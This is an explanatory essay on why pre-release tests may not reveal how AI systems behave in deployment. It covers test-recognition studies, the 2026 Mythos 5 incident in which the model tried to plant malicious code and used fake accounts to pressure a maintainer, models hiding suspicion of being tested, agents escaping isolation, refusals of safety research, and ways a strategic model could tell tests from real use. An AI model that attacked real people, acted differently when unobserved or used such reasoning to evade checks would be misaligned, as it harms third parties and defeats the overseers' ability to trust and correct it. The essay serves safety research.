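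### What a situation would cost to fake

A model can't easily prove that a situation is real. Kovarik and colleagues argue that it can instead estimate how much time and money it would take to stage the situation as a test, and whether anyone would spend that much. If someone tells a model that they control a country's nuclear weapons and asks whether to make it ruler of the world, the model should assume this is a test, because the message took about a minute to write. It should also treat a published benchmark as a test, because running one costs perhaps a few hundred dollars.

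At the other extreme, suppose a model works on cyber-espionage with unrestricted internet access, chooses its own targets and reads whatever private documents it finds. A fake environment would need to contain a consistent version of everything the model might look at. 100 facts form 4,950 pairs that could contradict each other, and 1,000 facts form 499,500. The testers have to get every pair right because the model needs only a few oddities to identify the situation as a likely test.

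Even a single fact can be hard to fake. To convince a model with internet access that it is summer, testers would have to change the date on every web page and remove the Christmas promotions from online shops. Some records, such as blockchain timestamps, would be practically impossible to alter.

Kovarik and colleagues conclude that tests before release alone give no assurance that a powerful AI won't try to seize power when it gets the chance. This conclusion applies to a model that is capable, misaligned and strategic, and that knows roughly how its developers test it. They don't argue that such a model is likely. They also conjecture, without proof, that the most dangerous situations are the hardest to fake, because important work tends to require a lot of real information.

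The conjecture seems much stronger for agents than for chatbots. Someone asking a chatbot for help with a weapon might send only a few sentences, which a tester can write just as easily. The argument therefore applies mostly to systems with wide access and real powers.

One reader objected that a model can't determine when a test was made. A situation that would be too expensive to fake in 2028 might be cheap to fake in 2032, and whenever the model detected a mistake, testers could pause it, correct the mistake and continue from an earlier point. Kovarik and colleagues reply that a capable model would keep detecting mistakes, and that correcting some of them would require testers to go back a long way. They add that a model that took a real opportunity to seize power in 2028 wouldn't face a test in 2032, because nobody would be around to run it.

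### Possible countermeasures

Developers could make tests harder to recognise by giving the model less information, but the restrictions have to apply in real use too. If developers cut off internet access only in tests, having access becomes a sign of real use. Similarly, if testers can only fake blurry video, the developer could lower the resolution of the cameras in real use. Kovarik and colleagues think some restrictions are worth trying, but doubt that they will work where the stakes are highest. An AI can't do someone's taxes without knowing their income, and under time pressure people tend to give an assistant whatever it asks for.

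Another idea is to add flaws to real use, so that a flaw no longer suggests a test. Kovarik and colleagues think this is a bad idea, because developers can only imitate the flaws they have thought of. Developers also can't corrupt information that the task depends on, so the model could look for flaws there.

Developers could instead tell the model about the problem and ask for its help. It would agree not to investigate its surroundings more than the task requires, and to report if it became confident that it was in a test or in real use. Breaking the agreement would be a warning sign. However, some tasks reveal so much that even a well-behaved model would become confident, which would produce false alarms. A company with a lot of money at stake might also find reasons to dismiss the warnings.

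Kovarik and colleagues are most optimistic about tests built from the tester's real work. Faking the inside of an AI company would be very expensive for an academic, but the company already has the documents, code and staff. OpenAI's replays, which GPT-5.2 rarely identified as tests, are one example of this approach.

Such tests still have to cut the model off from real consequences. Suppose a researcher submits a real grant proposal and then tests whether several models would have sabotaged it. The deadline has passed by then, so the researcher has to hide the date, the confirmation email and the status page of the funder's website from the models. Hiding this evidence is manageable for a grant proposal but would be much harder for a military operation.

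Even perfectly realistic tests would have to be frequent to catch a model that misbehaves at random. If developers ran one test before every real task, there would be about a 50% chance that the first misbehaviour came in a test rather than in real use. With nine tests before every task, the chance would rise to 90%, but a model that does a million tasks a day would need nine million tests a day. Monitoring real use is usually cheaper, but it may be too late if the first serious failure is irreversible.

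### Whether noticing a test changes behaviour

The strategies above are hypothetical, but *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether four existing models would sabotage safety research. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each played a research assistant inside an AI company. Some tasks, such as helping to make its own successor less inclined to protect itself, gave the model a motive for sabotage.

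The UK AI Security Institute's team first checked whether its simulation looked real. It had another model simulate coding sessions, using the same tasks as real sessions in which the institute's staff had used Claude. The team showed the three Claude models a real and a simulated session side by side. Two did no better than chance at picking the simulated one, and the best was right 62% of the time.

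The models could, however, distinguish the sabotage scenarios from ordinary sessions, often because the stakes were unusually high. So the simulated tools and users were convincing, but the tasks still looked like tests. This matters less if a real task with equally high stakes would make the models just as suspicious, but nobody can check that until models do such work.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do the safety research, so those runs are little evidence of whether they would have sabotaged it. When the models reasoned before acting, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. The results are decent evidence that the models don't sabotage research at every opportunity, but very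 weak evidence that they wouldn't do so once they were sure they weren't being tested, which Souly and colleagues list as a limitation.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how well 37 open models, all much smaller than the leading models, could tell test transcripts from real ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study.

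Much of this ability came from recognising the format of a test. When Nayan and colleagues used other prompts, in which benchmark-style wording was no longer a reliable sign of a test, the best score fell to 0.622, and one Gemma model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to chance.

The framing of a request changed models' behaviour, but not in a consistent direction. When Nayan and colleagues told one model that a situation was hypothetical, its rate of firm refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%. In another experiment, they tested 35 models on harmful requests with different framings added. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% of those that mentioned a grader and 12.2% of those that described the situation as real.

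These models therefore became slightly safer when someone told them that the situation was real, whereas a model waiting until real use to misbehave would become less safe. This is not very reassuring, because the claim is easy to make and a strategic model would ignore it. Nayan and colleagues also tested 15 correlations between their measures. Only one was statistically significant, a strong link between how well a model detected tests and how well it resisted the framing of a request. They conclude that no single awareness score reliably predicts how safely a model will behave in deployment.

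A model's behaviour also depends on what it infers the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its safety. A tester who counted all mentions of a test together would miss this difference.

Developers can reduce evaluation awareness somewhat. Anthropic ran its Petri tool on ten models and found that making scenarios more plausible and filtering out unrealistic ones made the models less likely to notice the test. But training may increase evaluation awareness. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, researchers removed examples that mentioned evaluation from the early part of a short training run, but the model still mentioned evaluation more often as training went on.

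### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 under more realistic conditions. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. To see the model's full abilities, the institute switched off some safety filters and deliberately left internet access on. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

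Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted. It no longer enables internet access by default, which makes its tests safer but probably also easier for models to recognise.

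Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If this was only a mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by going back to a point just before the attack. Agents on long tasks keep a written summary of their earlier work, and the researchers edited that summary to say or suggest that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue, with simulated tools and no internet access.

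The edits did not lower the attack rate. Even with 16 of them in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four edits were enough for it to say more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Several other models also continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they answered that it would harm real people. This result depends partly on which question the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

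Järviniemi and colleagues then ran 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Three newer Claude models did so in at most 1% of runs.

A model that suspects a test of its alignment can look safer than it is. The newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect such a test than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the newer models' improvement this explains. A model can also look more dangerous than it is if it suspects that the victims are fake. Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated, so it may have attacked partly because it thought nobody could get hurt.

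### What the incident says about strategic intent

Mythos 5 attacked during a test, in text that its testers could read, and often insisted that the target was fake. The patient model that Kovarik and colleagues describe would instead attack only when it was sure that the situation was real and that it could get away with it.

Järviniemi and colleagues think "motivated reasoning" is the more likely explanation, meaning that the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real. All 15 supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model did. The researchers suspect that training rewards models for completing tasks even when the reasoning is bad, but they don't know enough about the training to confirm this.

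Mythos 5 was also poor at judging what would be hard to fake. In 12% of its answers about the maintainer, it cited the date, 2026, as evidence that its surroundings were artificial, although Anthropic had released it in June 2026. In one of the later simulations it made the reverse mistake, arguing that a website must be real because nobody running a test could have forged its security certificate. Another language model was making up the website's responses, which took almost no effort.

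These mistakes suggest that Mythos 5 could not have carried out the staging-cost strategy reliably, though a more capable model might be able to. They also don't rule out strategic intent in any model, because a model waiting for a better opportunity would look harmless in all these experiments. The incident is better evidence that a model can do serious harm without any such plan.

Models can also do harm because they wrongly believe they are in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected the models to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model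 says its surroundings are simulated.

### Reading a model's internal activity

If developers could read a model's thoughts, they could look for bad intentions directly instead of inferring them from behaviour. Kovarik and colleagues accept this reply to their argument, but point out that the assurance would then come from reading the thoughts and not from the test. Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough to find bad intentions. In one incident Anthropic investigated, a monitor that read the reasoning would probably have missed the problem, because the model had argued that its actions were acceptable.

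Nayan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small Gemma models. The classifiers separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.98, even after rewording had pushed the models' own answers below chance. So a model can contain information about whether it is being tested without revealing it in its answers. When the researchers altered this activity, the models' behaviour changed on three other tasks. Random alterations had no such effect, so the information probably influences what the models do.

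Some newer tools describe a model's internal activity in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One copy turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The other is trained to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain.

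Anthropic used this tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods.

Developers might also be able to train a model not to use information about whether it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro trained open models with a penalty for carrying a signal, readable at one point in the network, of whether they were in a test or in deployment. This reduced several kinds of bad behaviour that he had tied to such signals, with no measurable loss of usefulness. But in some cases the behaviour stopped while the signal remained, and in others the behaviour came back as the penalty increased. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the training makes strategies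 that rely on these signals harder but can't guarantee they are gone.

Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand neural networks completely to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic made the change partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read only the text will probably miss more. Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools that translate internal activity into words, but the team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

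Deployment awareness is particularly hard for these tools to detect. Developers usually build and check them on internal activity recorded during tests, and Kovarik and colleagues point out that a thought like "this is definitely not a test" might never appear in such recordings. A tool could therefore perform well on every example its developers have and still fail to recognise that thought. Monitoring during deployment might catch it, but by then the model already has the access it needs to cause harm.

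## Whether results from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones

Developers can try their tests and tools on weaker models first, where a mistake is less likely to do serious damage. This is a kind of sub-scale test, because the weaker model stands in for a system that will have more power to affect the world. But the stronger model may be able to do things the weaker one couldn't, and it may behave differently even in situations both can handle. There is much better evidence about changes in ability than about changes in behaviour.

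### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as language models grew. On some benchmarks, models did no better than guessing until they were very large. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) quotes their definition, including the claim that nobody could predict such abilities by simply extrapolating from smaller models.

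In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that much of the abruptness came from how researchers scored the tasks. Consider a hacking task with 50 steps, in which a single mistake ruins the attempt. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing the task is

$$p^{50}$$

| Accuracy on each step | Average steps before a mistake or the end | Chance of completing all 50 |
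|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 18 | 8% |
| 97% | 25 | 22% |
| 99% | 39 | 60% |

As a model's accuracy on each step of a long task rises smoothly from 90% to 99%, its success rate on the whole task goes from almost nothing to well over half. A tester who ran the 90% model 20 times and recorded only complete successes would have about a 90% chance of seeing none. Counting the steps completed in each run would have shown that the model was already getting a fair way into the task.

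This explains the jump but doesn't make it harmless, because a company under attack cares whether the whole attack works. The jump is also still hard to forecast. If someone predicts that the next model will get 97% of steps right and it gets 99%, they will forecast a 22% success rate for the whole attack when the true rate is 60%.

Scoring doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites evidence that models of the same size can do a task reliably or fail at it completely, depending on the random numbers training starts from. Larger models succeed more often. The paper also finds that small models improve suddenly during training, when they learn which earlier words to use for the task.

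A single small model may lack an ability only by chance. If 10% of training runs at a given size produce the ability, one run probably won't, but ten runs have a 65% chance of producing at least one model that has it. Training ten small models is usually much cheaper than training one large one, so this seems like a practical way to get an early warning.

### Forecasting a larger model

Researchers can predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, better than they can predict its abilities. The usual formula is

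$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training data, and E is a floor that no amount of either can lower. Researchers find the other constants by fitting the formula to models they have already trained.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that this formula works for models with as few as 4 million parameters if their training settings are tuned thoroughly. Many researchers had concluded that it was unreliable for very small models. No pattern was visible with only four combinations of settings at each size, but with 256, a formula fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters gave accurate predictions for one with 268 million.

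Extrapolating far beyond the tested sizes is risky because small errors grow. Suppose loss falls from 4.00 to 2.96 as a model grows from 4 million to 34 million parameters, with plenty of data throughout. A curve that levels off at a loss of 1 and one that levels off at 1.5 can both fit these results, and they differ by at most 0.015 between those sizes. At 100 billion parameters, the first gives a loss of 1.40 and the second 1.69. Short climate tests have a similar weakness because they can't reveal the slow feedbacks that determine the long-term response.

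Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared two network designs. One did better across the sizes they tested. The prediction that it would stay ahead in much larger models depended on whether they assumed both designs had the same floor, and results from the small models couldn't settle that.

A good forecast of a model's loss is not enough to predict what the model will be able to do. Models trained on the same data to the same loss have roughly equal abilities, but researchers can't tell from this which abilities a lower loss will bring. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. On some tasks, performance fell as models grew, or fell and then rose.

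In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) get more information from models that still fail. They show a model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each next word, giving extra weight to informative places such as rare words. A model that can't solve a problem alone may still assign a high probability to the crucial step once it has read the steps before it. The method roughly halved the error in forecasts of accuracy later in training, after up to 18 times as much computation.

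The method could be useful for testing dangerous abilities, since a tester could use the written record of a real cyberattack as the expert solution. But the tester has to know which ability to look for and have an expert solution to a task that requires it. A model that would break into a network in a quite different way might not look promising on this measure. The choice of benchmark also matters. *Signal and Noise* (2025) finds that a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio is a good guide to how useful it is for predicting the performance of large models from that of small ones.

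### From no successes to no failures

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network. Two later OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) gives the counts in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

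These are small samples, but the difference is far too large to be luck. Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%, and ten failures in a row would be unlikely if it were above about 26%. The institute had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive said he had expected it to hold for much longer.

The result is a weaker guide to attacks on real companies because nobody was actively defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, including GPT-5.6 Sol's, so that can't explain the difference between the models.

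Separate tests on smaller tasks showed much less change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on individual network-attack tasks rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Success rose from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and from 51% to 52% on evading detection. An attack that needed 50 steps, each with a 94% chance of success, would succeed about 5% of the time, so a rise of a few points at each step could make an attack that usually fails usually succeed. This is only an illustration, because Irregular measured success on whole tasks rather than single steps, and its tasks were different from AISI's.

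Measuring partial progress on a task can give some warning before any model can complete it. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports results from an earlier 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which no model had completed. With the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

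The timing was much harder to predict. A straight line through those two averages would reach 32 steps about four years later, but by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. There were earlier signs that progress might be faster than the averages alone suggested, since the best single run had already reached step 22 and larger computing budgets helped considerably.

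Developers can repeat a capability test on the new model before releasing it, so they don't have to rely on such forecasts for the final decision. For example, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Repeating a test of dispositions is less reassuring, because a stronger model may also be better at recognising the test and hiding how it would otherwise behave. Evidence from weaker models, which are worse at hiding their behaviour, therefore matters more for dispositions than for capabilities.

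### The first critical try

The best-known argument that evidence from weaker systems won't be enough comes from a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a later edited version, MIRI's *agi ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first run of a system whose failure would be beyond recovery. Alignment here means giving an AI goals that don't lead it to kill or disempower people. Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn from weaker systems first, but points out that nobody can learn from an error that kills everyone.

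Lessons from weaker systems might not carry over to stronger ones. Developers can only train and correct an AI in conditions where its mistakes are survivable, so its good behaviour has to extend to conditions where they aren't. This problem is closely related to the safe-to-dangerous shift, but Yudkowsky adds that the system itself will have changed. A more intelligent AI has options that a weaker one never had to consider. For example, if an AI can't escape from its developers, they can't observe what it would do if it could escape.

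Yudkowsky also expects many problems to appear late, including AIs deceiving their developers by pretending to be aligned. He suggests guessing, in the absence of other information, that this problem arises around the middle of the sequence. About half of the problems would then first appear after AIs had started to hide them.

Researchers could try to produce the problems expected in stronger systems early, in a laboratory. For this to be enough, they would have to predict all the problems that matter, reproduce them in weaker systems, and find solutions that still work in stronger ones. Yudkowsky doubts that they will manage all three, particularly if abilities improve so quickly that many problems appear together. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people invented contraception after a rapid burst of technology.

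Yudkowsky acknowledges that the estimate of half is a guess from ignorance, and evolution is a single example that differs from AI training in many ways. The more basic point, which depends on neither, is that if a failure is beyond recovery, every observation made before it comes from a system that hadn't failed in that way.

### Learning something and learning enough

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in 2026, complaining that critics kept treating it as a claim that experiments are useless. In the new version, he explicitly grants that people learn something from earlier trials. The question is whether they learn enough for the first real attempt to work.

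His main examples come from spaceflight. NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, just before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, built up in the pipes, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and knew the relevant physics very well. This helped, but no test on Earth had reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

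A plan for correcting mistakes can also fail. In 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to help preserve its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. Yudkowsky argues that being able to update a spacecraft is very useful but doesn't make it as easy to repair as a car.

Nate Soares and Yudkowsky put the same idea more sharply in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals, and "after", when it must never try to kill everyone because it would succeed. A method that has worked only before the gap has not been tested in the situation it is meant for.

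These examples show that careful engineers with good tests sometimes fail at the first real attempt. They can't show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose them for being failures. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the Moon landing. They do it by practising in situations that are similar enough but less dangerous.

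Yudkowsky reasonably answers that NASA understood its rockets far better than anyone understands the inside of a large AI model. A rocket also can't detect that a launch is real and behave differently as a result, as an AI model might. But a developer can run thousands of experiments on a weaker AI in the time NASA needed to build one probe.

### What failures in weaker systems can teach

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, objected in 2022 that Yudkowsky often conflated the claim that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expected ordinary trial and error to reveal a great deal about which methods work.

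Sam Marks replied more specifically that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Developers could then catch clumsy attempts, study what caused them and try out solutions. Carlsmith similarly thinks people might catch an AI trying to seize power and learn from the attempt.

The July 2026 incident supports part of this, because researchers learned a good deal by replaying Claude Mythos 5's attack. But the model seems to have been trying to finish a task, and it showed no sign of a long-term plan. The replies are therefore well supported on studying harmful behaviour in general, but less so on studying a model that patiently conceals its goals.

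How far results must carry over depends on when AIs become able to hide deception and when they become able to take over. On a scale of ability from 1 to 10, for example, AIs might start trying to deceive people at level 3, become able to hide it reliably at level 5, and become able to take over at level 9. Developers could then study deception that arises naturally only between levels 3 and 5, and what they learned would have to work at level 9. If AIs couldn't hide deception reliably until level 9, developers could keep studying it almost until AIs were able to take over.

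Even within the useful range, studying deception might be difficult. Just below level 5, most deceptive models would escape notice, so if researchers tried a new training method and then found no deception, they couldn't be sure whether they had removed it or taught the model to hide it better. Models far below level 5 would be easier to catch but may be less similar to the ones that matter.

One critic of Yudkowsky and Soares argues that no single gap separates weaker systems from stronger ones, because companies release a long series of models, each slightly more capable and more widely used than the last. The critic expects that a tendency to act covertly would grow or shrink gradually along the series, and that someone would notice it well before any model could take over. The critic also finds it implausible that one generation would lie in wait so that a later one could act.

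The evidence can change suddenly even if ability rises gradually. In the 50-step task, a small improvement in each step can produce a large change in the result, and the same could happen with a model's ability to conceal a plan. This objection is weaker if the models have different goals, because an early model would have little reason to wait for a later one whose goals it doesn't share.

### Whether a critical try has to happen

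Carlsmith also asks whether developers could avoid reaching a first critical try. He starts from decisive strategic advantage, meaning that AIs would succeed if they tried to disempower humanity. He distinguishes four versions, which differ in how many AIs would have to act and how closely they would have to coordinate.

| Kind of advantage | What would have to go wrong | Prospects for avoiding it |
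|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries to take over | Worth aiming for, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs agree to act together | Harder, because people may rely on some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power within a short period, without any agreement | Harder still, because preventing communication isn't enough |
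| Long-term correlation | Many AIs seek power over a long period, without any agreement | Easier than the short-term version, because people have time to respond |

If no single AI could take over, a developer could discover that one model was seeking power, shut it down and apply the lessons to the next one, even if the failure was very serious. This is probably the best reason to care whether any one system could take over alone.

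People may need other AIs to restrain the most powerful one, for example by defending networks against it. Those defenders could have a decisive advantage if they all cooperated with the AI they were meant to restrain. Developers could try to prevent this by controlling how AIs communicate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents found a way around their isolation, which suggests that this control won't be easy, even with current models.

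AIs can also act together without agreeing to. A war or natural disaster could give many of them an opportunity at once, and if one AI visibly tried to seize power, others might decide it was a good time to do the same. Copies of one model are especially likely to respond alike because they share the same dispositions. Testing whether a single copy could take over would miss this danger.

Carlsmith doesn't think that reaching a critical try means disaster. The danger depends on how likely failure is, given everything people have learned by then. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, in a sense, because the water could contain poison, but nobody worries about this, since there is very good reason to think it doesn't.

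### How much transfers

Yudkowsky and his critics agree that researchers can learn something about stronger systems from weaker ones, so they disagree mostly about how much of it will still be true when failure is no longer survivable.

Even if most solutions carry over from weaker models to a powerful one, that might not be enough. Suppose 20 separate problems could each be fatal in a powerful AI, and researchers solve all of them in weaker models. If each solution has a 95% chance of still working, independently of the others, there is a 36% chance that all 20 will work. At 99%, the chance is 82%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real solutions wouldn't be independent and one safeguard might catch what another missed. Still, two people could both be impressed by the evidence from weaker models and reach very different conclusions about the risk, because one puts the chance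 for each solution at 95% and the other at 99%.

Researchers could measure transfer between existing models by developing a safety method on one generation, publishing a prediction of how well it will work on the next, and then testing that prediction. Repeating this across increasingly large differences in ability would show how quickly the predictions get worse. OpenAI's replays already do something similar for everyday misbehaviour, but mostly between quite similar models.

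Existing results suggest that behaviour can be hard to predict even one model generation ahead. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues simulated, yet it received fewer than half as many serious flags in OpenAI's replays of ordinary coding tasks. Either comparison alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other, although Astra's suspicion that the simulated targets were fake may account for some of the difference.

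Tests of whether safety methods carry over from weaker models to stronger ones cannot include a model able to take over. If the methods kept working across large jumps in ability, that would be a good reason to expect them to work across the next one, though it would still be an extrapolation. Frequent failures across small jumps would be a strong warning, and developers could discover them without taking any unusual risk.

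### Checking safety methods on similar, safer problems

Another proposal is to test how well the tools for making an AI safe work, as well as whether a particular AI is safe. Researchers would try the tools on problems that resemble the dangerous one but have answers people can check. Aerospace engineers do this when they put spacecraft parts in vacuum chambers or shake them to imitate a launch.

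Developers want AIs to be honest about questions that no human can answer, but they can't grade the replies. They could instead train a model to be honest using only questions that ten-year-olds can answer, then check whether it is also honest about questions that take a PhD to answer. To test methods for detecting hidden goals, one team could secretly train a model to misbehave in certain situations and ask another team to find out what is wrong with it. Since the first team knows the answer, it can measure how often the second team's methods find the problem. Developers need that rate to judge how much to trust a test that finds nothing wrong.

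A tool can do well on a test problem for reasons unrelated to real danger. In one competition to detect hidden triggers planted in AI models, some methods did well by searching for simple patterns, because most of the planted triggers were simple. The people who proposed testing on such problems recommend using many different ones that share only the feature researchers care about. For instance, a method for extending honesty from easy questions to hard ones should also extend it from one subject to another.

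Yudkowsky's Mars Observer example applies to this proposal, since NASA could also test in vacuum chambers. A planted fault is also probably easier to find than one a capable model is trying to hide. Failures on these problems are therefore more informative than successes. A tool that can't find a planted fault is very unlikely to find a better-hidden one in a stronger model, which even a tool that finds every planted fault might miss.

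## Expanding deployment in steps and watching the results

After running tests and studying weaker models, a developer will still have some doubt about how a system will behave in real use. One response is staged deployment, which means releasing the system in progressively larger steps and deciding after each one whether to continue. The early steps also test the system with real users. Failures can cause real harm, so each step has to be small enough for people to tolerate its failures.

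### How the steps work

Suppose a company has built an agent that pays bills. Its staff use the agent for two weeks, then 1,000 customers use it for a month, then 50,000, and finally everyone. Before each step, the company writes down a stopping rule, such as pausing if the agent makes any unauthorised payment. It also needs monitoring that would detect such a payment and a way to withdraw the agent, such as reverting to an older version.

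A stopping rule is only useful if the step is large enough for the failures that trigger it to appear. If one payment in 100,000 is unauthorised, the company needs about 300,000 payments for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such payment. If 1,000 customers each pay ten bills in a month, the company sees 10,000 payments and has about a 90% chance of finding no unauthorised ones.

### What companies did in 2026

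Anthropic used to let its staff start working with a new model once it passed the tests run during training. For Claude Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour check before staff could use the model as an agent, according to Anthropic's safety report on the model. A team ran about a dozen kinds of test, including a replay of a week of real coding requests. The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and recommended going ahead.

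The most worrying behaviour appeared only after staff began using the model. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions, and changed the model's training in response. When monitoring the model's outputs, the company found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 and clear dishonesty in fewer than one in 500,000.

Anthropic gives several reasons why the 24-hour check missed this. Its automated tester cannot easily simulate very long tasks, rare behaviour takes many trials to detect, and a small group of testers can't reproduce the variety of a whole company's work. The internal step therefore worked as intended, although some outside pilot users had also received the earlier versions.

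Anthropic then gave the model to a group of vetted partners, and later to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company had not yet developed the safeguards needed for general release and that, to its knowledge, nobody else had either. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of similar ability that hands questions on some risky topics to an older model, which Anthropic reported happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) adds that the company was deliberately cautious at launch and expected to divert fewer harmless requests as testing continued. The less restricted version is still available only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

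OpenAI followed a similar sequence with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it. On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A developer can discover within a few days that a model deletes files, but needs much longer to discover that people are becoming dependent on it.

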